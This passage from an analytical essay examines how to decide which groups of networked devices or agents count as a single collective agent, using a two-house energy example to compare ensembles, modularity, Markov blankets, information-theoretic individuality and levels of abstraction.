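A SCEL ensemble consists of components but is not itself one, whereas a holon can be both a group and a component. In his 2026 paper on macro-programming, Casadei explains that nested holons form hierarchies, called holarchies, in which every level has the same kind of explicit description.

House A could be a holon made of four devices and also one part of a street holon. The street's software might send house A a request to use 2 kilowatts less, and house A's software would determine whether to slow the heat pump or draw on the battery. The street's software would not need information about the battery. But the designer has to choose the house and the street as levels, and could also add a district above the street.

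Macro-programming also starts with the group. *Macroprogramming* (Casadei, 2022) defines it as expressing a system's large-scale behaviour in a single program. Early uses included wireless sensor networks, where programmers wanted information about an area and cared little about any particular sensor. The same program can run on a network of 50 sensors or 100, although the smaller network might perform worse. The program that describes the group can therefore stay the same while the group's membership changes.

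An engineer might write "keep the two houses' combined demand below 6 kilowatts". A compiler or other software then has to turn that single program into separate instructions for each device, so no central controller is necessary. Each hub might, for example, report its house's demand to the other and delay its own heat pump when the total nears the limit. Aggregate programming is one way to derive such instructions, but Casadei says in the 2026 paper that it seems hardly applicable to composites such as house A. It suits a street of similar hubs better. He also says that macro-programming still lacks both a theory and a principled practice of how languages and supporting software should work together.

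The engineer already mentions the two houses in the instruction. Macro-programming can derive what the devices inside a boundary should do, but someone has to define the boundary first.

### Receiving a message and belonging to an agent

Membership rules determine which devices receive a message, share data or carry out a task, and which leader a device follows. None of these rules tests whether the resulting group is an agent.

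In SCEL, every component publishes an identifier, so an engineer can write a predicate that selects any of the 255 possible groups in the two-house example. The predicate "the identifier is battery A or thermostat B" works well as an address for a message, but it doesn't indicate that the pair is a poor candidate for a collective agent.

The members of an ensemble may be competitors. In an example from De Nicola and colleagues, a customer asks a broker for a hotel room. The broker has no fixed list of hotels, so it forwards the request to every component that publishes itself as a hotel in the right place, with enough stars and a low enough price. Each hotel with a free room sends the customer its own offer, and the customer books one. The hotels belong to the same ensemble, but each gains if the customer rejects the others. De Nicola and colleagues describe ensembles in general as components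 that pool their resources and capabilities, but the predicate doesn't test for pooling.

A membership rule can still help to create a collective agent. If the batteries always act together on hub A's instructions, the rule partly explains their joint behaviour. A safety tester should therefore read such rules, since they show where engineers intended devices to cooperate. But the rules are less useful for finding unplanned collective agents, whose members may not match any group an engineer had in mind.

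### Overlaps, splits and false attributes

SCEL allows ensembles to overlap. At 19:00, battery A belongs to both the low-charge ensemble and the ensemble of everything in house A. It might receive an instruction through the first to stop discharging and another through the second to power the heat pump. Its policies can block one of them, but an engineer has to decide which. Overlap also makes it harder to treat each ensemble as an agent, because the battery would then be part of two agents with conflicting goals.

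Leader election avoids this problem by making each device follow exactly one leader, but a device that serves two groups can then belong to only one. Hub B, for example, coordinates house B and also exchanges messages with hub A. At some settings, the algorithm separates hub B from the three devices that depend on it.

If the link between the hubs fails and the network splits, battery B may still satisfy hub A's predicate, but the instruction can't reach it. Whether it is still in the ensemble depends on whether we define membership by the predicate or by what the message can affect. Membership is clearer under leader election. With a radius of 4, the single group of eight becomes two groups of four, because house B no longer receives messages from the old leader and elects its own.

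Casadei and colleagues prove that their groups settle once the network and the readings stop changing, and that the result does not depend on earlier disturbances. The two houses should therefore merge again after someone repairs the link. But the simulations always kept the network connected, so they did not test how well the groups work during a split. Bureš, Gerostathopoulos and Al Ali listed limited connectivity and uncertain knowledge among the problems they planned to work on next for DEECo.

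False attributes are harder to handle because the software tests a predicate against the values that each component publishes about itself. A battery whose faulty sensor always reports 10% charge never leaves the low-charge ensemble. A malicious device can publish "battery" as its type and receive every instruction meant for batteries. In leader election, a compromised hub can claim the highest strength and become the leader of every device within the radius.

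SCEL's policies offer limited protection. In the hotel example, the customer's software creates a unique key for each request and rejects any offer that does not contain it, which keeps out unsolicited messages. But if a two-star hotel published a rating of four stars, the broker's predicate would select it and the broker would send it the request with the key, so its offer would pass the customer's check. The compromised speaker in Ko and Jin's story likewise got in because it claimed an ability that the other objects lacked. To keep such components out, someone other than the component has to verify the attributes that the rule depends on.

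## Finding groups from the interactions between components

An analyst can also group devices by how they interact, ignoring what the devices publish about themselves. Such a method takes a record of which devices exchange messages, or of how each device's state changes over time, and returns one or more groups. It could find a group that no engineer planned.

### Near-decomposability

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon described an imaginary building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that insulate poorly. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has almost the same temperature.

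Simon called systems like this nearly decomposable. They have two properties:

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

After the first few hours, one thermometer per room therefore tells an observer nearly everything about how heat will move through the building.

The two houses are nearly decomposable if the devices within each house exchange messages every second, while the two hubs exchange only each house's total electricity use, once an hour. If heat pump A fails, the rest of house A can react within seconds. House B can react only after the next hourly report, and its reaction depends on house A's total, not on which device failed.

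An analyst finds the parts of such a system by listing the strength of every interaction and ignoring those below a cutoff. In one of Simon's examples, a cutoff just below the strength of a covalent bond divides a substance into its molecules. In the two houses, a cutoff of one message a minute gives two groups of four, and one message a day gives one group of eight.

An analyst can base the cutoff on the period they are studying, so it need not be arbitrary. They can treat house A on its own when studying the minute after a fault, but not when studying demand over a whole day.

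Some systems have a part that interacts strongly with nearly everything else. Simon's example was consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. A manufacturer's server that sends instructions every second to every heat pump in a street would likewise have strong links to the houses. Any cutoff low enough to keep each house together would also keep the server's links, so the whole street would form one group.

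### Modularity

Researchers who study networks call the search for densely connected groups community detection. A common method uses modularity, a score that Newman and Girvan introduced for a partition, which is a division of all components into groups that do not overlap. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

*Q* = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

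The sum runs over the groups. *L* is the number of links inside a group, *d* is the sum of its members' link counts, and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if someone rewired the network at random but kept each device's number of links the same. A group raises the score if it has more internal links than we would expect from random rewiring.

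Each house has 6 internal links. Its three ordinary devices have 3 links each and its hub has 4, so *d* is 13. The whole network has 13 links, so each house contributes 6/13 − (13/26)², or about 0.21, and the two together score 0.42.

| Partition | Modularity |
|---|---|
| House A; house B | 0.42 |
| House A with hub B; the rest of house B | 0.22 |
| Battery A with thermostat B; the rest of house A; the rest of house B | 0.11 |
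| All eight devices in one group | 0 |
| Eight single devices | −0.13 |

The division into two houses has the highest modularity score of the 4,140 ways to partition the eight devices. Modularity also gives a reason to reject battery A and thermostat B as a group. The pair has no internal links, so it contributes −(6/26)², or about −0.05, to the score.

A single group that contains the whole network always has a modularity of exactly 0, because it contains all the links and would also contain all of them by chance. Maximising modularity therefore never puts everything in one group if any other partition has a positive score, which seems to solve the stopping problem.

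Fortunato and Barthélemy say that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real groups, but random networks can also reach high scores by chance. An analyst should therefore compare the score with those of random networks of the same size. A large network has too many partitions to check them all, so software searches for a good one and may miss the best.

### The resolution limit

Now suppose that there are *n* houses in a closed ring, each with the same four devices as before, and that each hub has one link to the next hub on either side. Each house adds 6 internal links and 1 link to a neighbour, so the network has 7*n* links. We can compare two partitions with the formula:

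- If every house is its own group, *Q* = 6/7 − 1/*n*.
- If the groups are pairs of neighbouring houses, *Q* = 13/14 − 2/*n*.

| Houses in the ring | Separate houses | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.757 | 0.729 |
| 14 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 20 | 0.807 | 0.829 |
| 40 | 0.832 | 0.879 |

Pairs score higher once there are more than 14 houses, although nothing inside any house has changed, and neither have the links between neighbours.

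The change occurs because modularity compares the number of links between houses with the number expected by chance. In a randomly rewired ring of *n* houses, we would expect 14/*n* links between any two given houses. With 10 houses that is 1.4, so the single link between neighbours is fewer than expected. With 20 houses it is 0.7, so the single link is more than expected, and grouping the neighbours together raises modularity.

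The best groups get larger as the ring grows. Groups of three houses score higher than pairs once *n* exceeds 42, and groups of four score higher than groups of three once it exceeds 84. In a ring of 700 houses, the best groups have ten houses each. A safety tester who found these groups in a log of messages might suspect that ten houses were acting together, even though each hub was only exchanging messages with its neighbours.

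Fortunato and Barthélemy called this the resolution limit and proved that it is general. In their example, a ring of 30 groups with five members each, modularity is 0.876 when the groups are kept separate and 0.888 when neighboring groups are merged in pairs. Modularity can miss a group with fewer than about √(*m*/2) internal links, where *m* is the number of links in the network, even if every member is linked to every other. If the groups also have many links to one another, it can miss groups with up to a quarter of the network's links. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that an analyst has to look inside each group that modularity finds, because it may consist of several smaller ones.

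Software can do some of this grouping. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) tested a hierarchical algorithm on a ring of 24 groups of five. In each of three runs, the algorithm first returned groups that were too large, then split them correctly at the next level. For a street of houses, an analyst would get a hierarchy with clusters of houses at one level and separate houses at another, and would still need a reason to call one of these levels the agent.

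### The resolution parameter

Many programs let the analyst adjust the size of the groups. They multiply the chance term by a number γ, called the resolution parameter, as *ATLAS* (2025) does for a widely used algorithm called Louvain:

*Q*(γ) = Σ [ *L*/*m* − γ(*d*/2*m*)² ]

Larger values of γ favour more and smaller groups. Ordinary modularity sets γ to 1. In the two-house example, the best partition depends on γ as follows.

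| Resolution parameter γ | Best partition |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | All eight devices in one group |
| 0.15 to 2.17 | House A; house B |
| 2.17 to 2.89 | Each hub alone; the other three devices of each house together |
| Above 2.89 | Eight single devices |

In the ring, the separate houses score higher than the pairs only if γ is greater than *n*/14, which is 2 for 28 houses and 50 for 700. An analyst who already knows that the houses are the right groups can pick a value that returns them, but this doesn't help an analyst who is still trying to find the groups.

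For some networks, no value of γ identifies all the groups correctly. *Hierarchical community detection benchmark for heterogeneous inter-community connectivity* (2025) explains that this happens when the connections between two groups are stronger than those within the most loosely connected group. A value of γ low enough to keep the loose group together then merges the other two.

One possible guide is stability. The two-house partition is best for γ from 0.15 to 2.17, while the partition that isolates the hubs is best only from 2.17 to 2.89. Gim et al. (2025), in *Quantifying interdisciplinary synergy in higher STEM education*, used a related test on a network of academic subjects. They looked for the values of γ at which repeated runs of the algorithm agreed best, found three (0.56, 1.12 and 1.77), and used the groups from all of them. Stability can therefore rule out many partitions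 and still leave more than one. *Scaled Null-Adjusted Persistence* (2026) offers a different score with its own adjustable parameter, and recommends that analysts try a range of values and judge which level is most meaningful in their field.

Another score, the Constant Potts Model, uses a fixed threshold set by the analyst instead of a comparison with chance. It joins two groups if the share of possible links that exist between them is above this threshold. Two neighbouring houses have one of sixteen possible links between them, a share of 0.0625, and the devices within a house have all six possible links, a share of 1. Any threshold between these two values therefore makes each house its own group, however many houses are in the ring.

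This is an improvement for the street, and Traag and colleagues proved that the model has no resolution limit under their definition of the term. But *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that this definition guarantees little, because a method that put every connected network into one group would also satisfy it. That method would return the entire ring as one group.

### Markov blankets

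Message links show which devices communicate, but not how much their states depend on one another. Markov blankets address this second question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them in 1988 for networks of variables. A set of variables *B* is a blanket between some internal variables *I* and some external variables *E* if

*P*(*I*, *E* | *B*) = *P*(*I* | *B*) × *P*(*E* | *B*)

This means that once we know the state of *B*, we learn nothing more about *I* from the state of *E*. Researchers usually want the smallest set *B* for which this is true.

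*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example from Pearl. A burglar alarm reacts to movement and sometimes to power surges. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. If we know the state of both, knowing whether there was a burglar or whether Gloria phoned doesn't help us predict whether John phones.

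In a network of causes and effects, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. For example, if movement and power surges can both set off an alarm, surges belong to the blanket of movement even though they do not cause it. If we know that the alarm went off, learning that there was a surge makes it less likely that anything moved.

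Suppose that each device's state in the two houses depends directly only on the devices it is linked to, and that linked devices influence each other. A group's blanket is then every outside device linked to a member.

| Internal group | Blanket | Devices beyond the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Battery A | The other three devices of house A | House B |
| Thermostat, heat pump and battery of house A | Hub A | House B |
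| House A | Hub B | The other three devices of house B |
| House A with hub B | The other three devices of house B | None |
| Battery A with thermostat B | The other six devices | None |

Every group of devices in the example has a blanket, including the unlikely pair in the last row, so having a blanket does not make a group an agent.

The size of the blanket is more informative. Only four of the 255 possible groups have a blanket of one device with something beyond it: house A, house B, and the three ordinary devices of each house. This still leaves open whether hub A is part of the agent or the boundary around it. If we count the blanket as part of the agent, house A's three ordinary devices and hub A make up house A, which seems right. But house A's own blanket is hub B, so the same rule would also give us an agent made of house A and hub B.

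Blankets also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose we add the weather, which affects both thermostats. Hub A no longer separates the other three devices in its house from house B, because a cold reading in one house makes a cold reading in the other more likely. The blanket must now include the weather as well, even though no device has changed.

### Blankets as physical boundaries

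The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role. Under his free energy principle, living things persist by minimising free energy, which roughly measures how badly a system's internal model fits what it senses. A system needs a boundary to do this, and Friston identified that boundary with a Markov blanket. He divided the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

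In a 2013 paper, Friston tried to show such a boundary forming by itself. Bruineberg and colleagues go through his simulation step by step:

1. Particles move in a thick fluid and affect one another over short distances through physical and electrochemical forces. A third of the particles cannot exert electrochemical force on the others.
2. When the simulation ends, the researcher records which particles affect which others electrochemically.
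3. An algorithm selects the eight most densely connected particles, and the researcher labels them internal.
4. The researcher finds the blanket of those eight from the recorded connections.
5. Blanket particles that external particles affect directly are sensory, and the remaining blanket particles are active.

On a plot, the blanket particles surround the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles are close together and affect mainly their neighbours. They also ask why the analysis uses only the electrochemical forces, and note that a different threshold for counting a connection would change the result. Step 3 matters most for the boundary problem, because the calculation finds the blanket only after the researcher has chosen the group and decided that it will have eight members.

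Later researchers extended the idea to several levels. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes nested blankets, in which each cell has its own blanket and the cells together form an organism with a larger one. At the organism's level, some cells act as internal states and others as sensory or active states. Similarly, a heat pump's blanket could lie inside that of house A, and house A's blanket inside that of a virtual power plant. Nesting fits such cases well because the analyst doesn't have to choose one level, but for the same reason it doesn't show where the series should end.

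Bruineberg and colleagues object that this literature confuses what they call Pearl blankets, which are features of a model, with Friston blankets, which are supposed to be features of the world. Pearl's mathematics justifies only the first, and any claim about real boundaries needs further philosophical premises.

They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. A command from a patient's brain can make the leg move by activating neurons in the spine, and a doctor's hammer can activate the same neurons. The hammer is therefore another cause of one of the command's direct effects, so it belongs to the command's blanket. If blankets marked the boundary of an agent, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's boundary. Similarly, if a resident of House A can start the heat pump with a manual switch, the resident's hand belongs to the blanket of the hub's "start" command.

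The second objection is that blankets depend on the model. A more detailed model of the reflex would include the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the spine, and the blankets would move. Researchers choose how much detail to include based on their data and their question. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that we cannot determine where an agent ends simply by detecting blankets.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that the distinction is helpful but too sharp. They accept that drawing conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a modelling tool is dangerous, but prefer a continuum between the two readings. The philosopher Andy Clark had already taken a middle position. Bruineberg and colleagues report that he takes a blanket in a model to indicate some kind of boundary in the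 system, and holds that a system can have several such boundaries, which can change over time.

Other researchers use blankets without making the larger claim. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which develops a theory of agency, uses them to redescribe systems whose organisation it has already established on other grounds. It denies that having a blanket makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent. This seems the safest reading for connected devices, and it still leaves blankets a practical use. If hub B really is the blanket of house A, a tester who wants to predict house A can record hub B and ignore the other three devices in house B.

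### Algorithms that detect blankets

Most detection algorithms start from a target variable that the analyst chooses. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compares four standard ones. Three build the target's Markov blanket by first adding variables that still help to predict the target, given those already in the set, and then removing any that are unnecessary. The fourth tests each variable against the target while holding all the others fixed. The four performed about equally well.

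These algorithms can miss variables that matter only in combination. Suppose battery A charges when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time at random. The state of one switch doesn't help predict whether the battery is charging, but the states of both determine it. An algorithm that tests one variable at a time would add neither switch. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) proposes kOMB, an algorithm that considers adding sets of variables together. The paper presents kOMB as a proof of concept and includes a proof that it finds the correct blanket if certain assumptions about the data hold.

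A given target makes the task manageable, but the analyst has then already decided what is inside. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to work without one. Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element as internal, blanket or external. An element's label can change, but not directly from internal to external. If a resident's phone left house A, for example, its label would have to change from internal to blanket before it could become external.

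*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports the complaint that blankets are poorly suited to open systems with temporary or porous boundaries. Letting labels change over time partly answers this complaint, but it also makes blankets harder to find. Finding them is NP-hard even when nothing changes over time, so no known method is both exact and fast for every large case. Beck and Ramstead therefore use approximations.

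*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, writes out its central equation:

***x***(*t*) = *A* ***x***(*t* − 1) + noise

Here ***x*** contains a summary of the environment, the blanket and the interior, and the matrix *A* determines how each affects the others from one moment to the next. The algorithm fixes two blocks of *A* at zero, so the environment and the interior can affect each other only through the blanket. It then searches for the labels and the remaining values of *A* that best explain the data.

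The zeros are an assumption, so a set of labels is not evidence that the system has a blanket. An analyst would have to check whether a model without the zeros explains the data better. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* adds that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, without any information about what it should mean or do.

In the two-house example, even perfect data might not determine the boundary. One solution puts the three ordinary devices of house A inside, with hub A as the blanket. Another puts all of house A inside, with hub B as the blanket. If the two houses behave alike, these solutions are mirror images with inside and outside exchanged, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

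### Individuals that carry information forward

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is a group that carries information from its past into its future. They wanted a definition that doesn't require a membrane or other physical boundary, so that it could apply to ant colonies, viruses, and cultural and technological systems as well as to animals.

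The theory uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much knowing *X* reduces our uncertainty about *Y*. An analyst divides the world into a system *S* and an environment *E*, and asks how well their states at step *n* predict the system's state at step *n* + 1. Three quantities correspond to three kinds of individual:

- Organismal individuality, *A\** = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ), is what the system's present state tells us about its next state.
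- Colonial individuality, *A* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ | *E*ₙ), is what the system's present state adds if we already know the environment.
- Environmental determination, *nC* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *E*ₙ | *S*ₙ), is what the environment adds if we already know the system.

Suppose house A is always in one of two modes, normal or saving, and the electricity supplier sends one of two signals, high or low. All four combinations of mode and signal are equally likely to begin with. The table gives the three quantities in bits for four ways the house might choose its next mode.

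| How house A chooses its next mode | *A\** | *A* | *nC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its present mode and ignores a random signal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It follows a random signal and ignores its present mode | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It changes mode if a random signal is high, and otherwise keeps it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps its present mode, which always matches a constant signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second house resembles a whirlpool that exists only because of temperature differences in the surrounding water. In the third, the mode and the signal predict what happens next only when combined. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes that adapt by constantly interacting with their surroundings. The fourth house, like a well-adapted organism, already contains the relevant information about its environment.

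Krakauer and colleagues keep all the groupings that score well, and say explicitly that they are not looking for the single best partition. They treat individuality as a matter of degree and allow individuals inside individuals, such as cells in bodies. House A and the pair of houses could therefore both qualify as individuals.

They also acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that *A\** and *A* never fall as an analyst adds components to the system. For example, two houses that each keep their present mode have an *A\** of 1 bit each and 2 bits together, even though neither house affects the other.

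Krakauer and colleagues say that precise boundaries would need an added penalty for the size of the system. If every device adds the same penalty, then whenever one house is worth including, an identical second house is too. The method will return one house alone only if the penalty rises faster than the number of devices.

We could also use two of the measures together. According to Krakauer and colleagues, there are grounds for including a component if it raises individuality and lowers environmental determination. This excludes the unconnected house, because adding it doesn't lower *nC*. If the hubs do coordinate, including house B makes some outside influences on house A internal, but also exposes the group to whatever influences house B, such as its residents. The group should grow only if the first effect is larger than the second. However, a group that contained everything would also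 pass, because it would have no outside influences.

### Stopping rules based on information

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* attributes a stricter rule to the same theory. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding any other species makes the prediction worse. The second condition sets a point at which to stop adding species. Adding a species never lowers the plain value of *A\**, however, so the comparison has to adjust for the size of the group. The rule also covers only what is in the model. The ecosystem study leaves out non-living factors, and a study of the two houses might leave out the weather.

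Measures of information can mistake copies for a single individual. If houses A and B have the same devices and always receive the same inputs, their recorded states may be identical, and either record can then be predicted from the other. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) starts from this problem and uses interventions to tell individuals apart. An experimenter could raise the target temperature in house A and see whether anything changes in house B. If nothing does, the houses are separate despite their identical records.

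The paper develops this idea for patterns in cellular automata, which are simple simulated worlds on a grid. Its method also has a parameter, *k*, and individuals appear, split and merge as *k* changes. The paper measures individuality by the range of *k* over which a split persists, much as an analyst might trust a partition that persists over a wide range of γ.

Some groups would not appear on a map of messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of language-model agents play a guessing game without communicating. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the experiment, the agents did not know how many others there were or what those others had guessed, only whether the group's result was too high or too low.

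Riedl tested whether the agents' joint behaviour contained synergy, which is information about the group's future that no agent's behaviour provides alone. Groups with plain instructions had a lot of synergy over time, but their agents were poorly aligned with one another. When each agent received a persona, the agents developed stable differences. In other groups, agents were told to think about the other agents, and these groups combined different roles with a shared goal. Synergy and alignment together predicted success in the game, but neither did so alone.

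The prompts changed how much each group worked as a unit, while the channels between the agents stayed the same. The agents sent each other no messages, so modularity measured from messages could not have detected this change. Riedl knew which agents were playing together and tested those groups. But a safety tester looking for unplanned groups would have to decide which ones to test, and thirty agents can form more than a billion groups.

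## Fixing the level of abstraction before asking what is an agent

The groups that modularity and Markov blankets identify depend on what the analyst records. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose a "method of abstraction", in which the analyst chooses and states the variables before asking what the system is like. By levels they mean ways of observing a system, and they doubt that the world itself comes in layers. On their view, an analyst who describes a street instead of a house has chosen different variables, but the street is not a higher kind of thing.

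### From variables to levels

The method has four basic definitions:

1. A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it may take, called its type. "Heat pump state", with the values *on* and *off*, is a typed variable.
2. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents.
3. A level of abstraction is a finite set of one or more observables.
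4. A behaviour is a condition that says which combinations of values the system can actually have.

Stating what a variable represents matters because two people can use the same name and type for different things. In one of Floridi and Sanders's examples, a researcher in Oxford records people's heights in feet and a colleague in Rome records them in metres. The same mismatch could occur if hubs A and B both reported a number called "demand", but one number was in kilowatts at that moment and the other was in kilowatt-hours since midnight.

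A variable's type also limits what it can record. A traffic light in Rome is red, amber or green, but one in Oxford sometimes shows red and amber together, which a variable with only those three values cannot record. A variable with the values *on* and *off* cannot record that a heat pump is running at half power.

An observable can be a measurement or an operation that takes an input and returns an output, so a thermostat's control rule can be an observable.

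The behaviour rules out combinations that the types allow. Each of the four lights at a junction can be green, but if they work properly they are never all green at once.

The same wine can be described at different levels of abstraction, each suited to a different purpose. A taster needs observables such as acidity and colour, a buyer needs the price and the supplier, and someone storing the wine needs the serving temperature and the years in which to drink it.

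### Gradients

A gradient of abstractions is a set of levels, each with its behaviour, together with relations that connect their observables. In a nested gradient, each level gives more detail than the one before. For example, the first level might contain only house A's total electricity use, and the second the use of each device. A total of 2.0 kilowatts could correspond to 1.5 for the heat pump, 0.4 for the battery, and 0.1 for the hub and thermostat together. The levels must also be consistent. If the behaviour at the first level limits the house to 3 kilowatts, the behaviour at the second must not allow the devices to use 4 kilowatts in total.

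In a disjoint gradient, the levels share no observables. Floridi (2008), in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook moving along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem random. A second observer, who sees only the rows, has the same trouble, but the two records together contain the whole game.

House A could look just as puzzling to the supplier. On some evenings, it draws much less electricity from the grid although nobody has turned anything off. A separate record of the battery's charge would show that the battery supplied the house on those evenings. Behaviour that looks random at one level may therefore be orderly but involve something that level leaves out.

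### Three criteria for an agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use the method to define an agent. A system is an agent at a given level if it is:

- interactive, which means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- autonomous, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptable, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

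The words "at a given level" are part of the definition. *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* (Floridi, 2010) gives the example of a rock. Someone who watches it with the naked eye from ten metres away for ten seconds does not see it respond to anything. Over a longer period, the rock absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night, and eventually erodes, so it is interactive at a level that includes those changes.

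A machine that plays noughts and crosses can gain and lose the status of an agent in the same way. Floridi and Sanders cite a 1961 article by Donald Michie, who built such a machine out of matchboxes. Each box stands for a board position and holds coloured beads that stand for moves. An operator draws a bead at random to choose the machine's move. After the game, the operator adds beads for the moves that led to a win, or removes beads for the moves that led to a loss.

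If an observer sees only the moves in one game, the machine counts as interactive and autonomous, because it replies to its opponent and can make the opening move, but nothing shows its rules changing. An observer of many games sees its play improve, so it also counts as adaptable and therefore as an agent. If the observer can also see the boxes and the operator's instructions, the machine no longer counts as adaptable, because the same instructions apply after every game. Floridi says the same of learning software, which appears to be an agent to a user who cannot see the code, but merely follows rules once the code is visible.

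Floridi and Sanders intend their account to cover groups as well. They say that organisations can play the role of moral agents, and that an agent need not have mental states or free will.

### House A at two levels

Suppose hub A starts the heating at 6:00 so that the room reaches 20 °C by 7:00. If the room is still colder than that at 7:00, the hub starts the heating ten minutes earlier the next day. If the room reaches 20 °C before 6:45, the hub starts it ten minutes later. After four cold mornings in a row, the heating starts at 5:20.

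The first level has two observables, the room temperature and the house's energy use, recorded every minute for a month. The second adds every control rule in the house and the hub's clock.

| Criterion | Only temperature and energy use visible | Every control rule visible |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes: energy use rises when an open window cools the room | Yes: the thermostat asks for heat when the room cools |
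| Autonomous | Yes: energy use rises early each morning even if the temperature has not changed | Yes: the hub's own clock starts the heating |
| Adaptable | Yes: the morning rise comes earlier after cold mornings | No: a fixed rule sets the next day's starting time |
| Agent? | Yes | No |

House A is therefore an agent at the first level but not at the second, although its behaviour is the same at both. The length of the record matters too. A single day's readings would not show the starting time changing, so the house would not be adaptable even at the first level.

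The first level leaves out the battery, just as a description in terms of messages leaves out the residents. If the only observable were the combined energy use of the two houses, nobody could ask whether the houses are one agent or two.

### What the criteria leave open about groups

Choosing a level of abstraction does not determine the agent's boundary. Suppose an analyst can see all the messages and control rules in both houses, and hub B sends hub A a request to delay its heat pump. If the candidate agent is house A, the request is an external stimulus and the delay is evidence of interactivity, but if the candidate is both houses together, the request is an internal event and the delay is evidence of autonomy. The observables are the same in both cases, so the analyst must decide separately which of them describe the agent and which describe its environment.

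The criteria are also too easy for groups to meet. Suppose battery A stops charging when the supplier sends a high-price signal, starts charging at 1:00 each night without any signal, and changes that time after days when it runs out of charge. At a level that shows this behaviour but hides the rule behind it, battery A meets all three criteria by itself. Any group that contains battery A then meets them too, because a change in the battery is a change in the group. So 128 of the 255 possible groups count as agents, including the group of battery A and thermostat B.

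An analyst can thus use the criteria to determine whether a group does certain things, but not whether its members do them together. An analyst looking for collective agents needs a further condition to rule out groups that merely contain an agent.

### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency using the idea of a reference frame, which fixes more than a list of observables. They say that each of their four conditions for agency requires the analyst to commit to something in advance.

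1. For the boundary, the analyst has to decide what is inside. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of what the person acts and observes with, or as a separate object.
2. For the source of action, the analyst has to choose which causes to include. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the movement does not originate in the wall, whereas a bird's wingbeat does seem to originate in the bird. Abel and colleagues draw here on a causal test for agents by Kenton and co-authors, whose result depends on the variables in the model. If a model of house A leaves out the manufacturer's server, for example, the heat pump may look like the source of a schedule that the server sent.
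3. For the goal, the analyst needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. If every outcome is worth zero, everything a system does is equally good, so this "goal" fits any behaviour at all. Possible principles include preferring simpler goals, or asking, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does, whether it is useful to describe the system as having goals.
4. For adaptation, the analyst has to decide which changes count. A thermostat that always asks for heat below 20 °C changes its output when the room cools, but its rule stays the same. It adapts if any change of output counts, and does not if only a change of rule does.

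Whether the thermostat counts as an agent therefore depends on the analyst's choices. One analyst might draw the boundary around its case and count any change of output as adaptation, while another might include the heat pump and require a change of rule. Floridi and Sanders already make the fourth commitment in their definition, where they count only a change of rule as adaptability.

This philosophical argument has no formal proof, and one of its steps needs more support. Even if each condition depends on the frame, the verdict on agency might not. For example, a rock might have no meaningful goal in any frame where it is the source of its own movement. It would then fail at least one condition in every frame, though not always the same one. If analysts could make the four commitments independently, they could choose one frame in which a system meets all the conditions and another in which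 it does not. But the boundary probably limits which causes count as internal, so the commitments may not be fully independent.

### What changes when the boundary moves

Jiang proves more precise results about one of these commitments, the boundary. We can adapt his smallest example of a pre-processing step to house A. Suppose a sensor reads 18.6 °C or 19.4 °C with equal probability, and a rounding step turns both into 19. The controller has only one action, which earns a reward of 1 if the sensor read 19.4 and 0 if it read 18.6. The controller always predicts a reward of 0.5.

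| | Rounding is part of the agent | Rounding is part of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | 18.6 or 19.4 | 19 |
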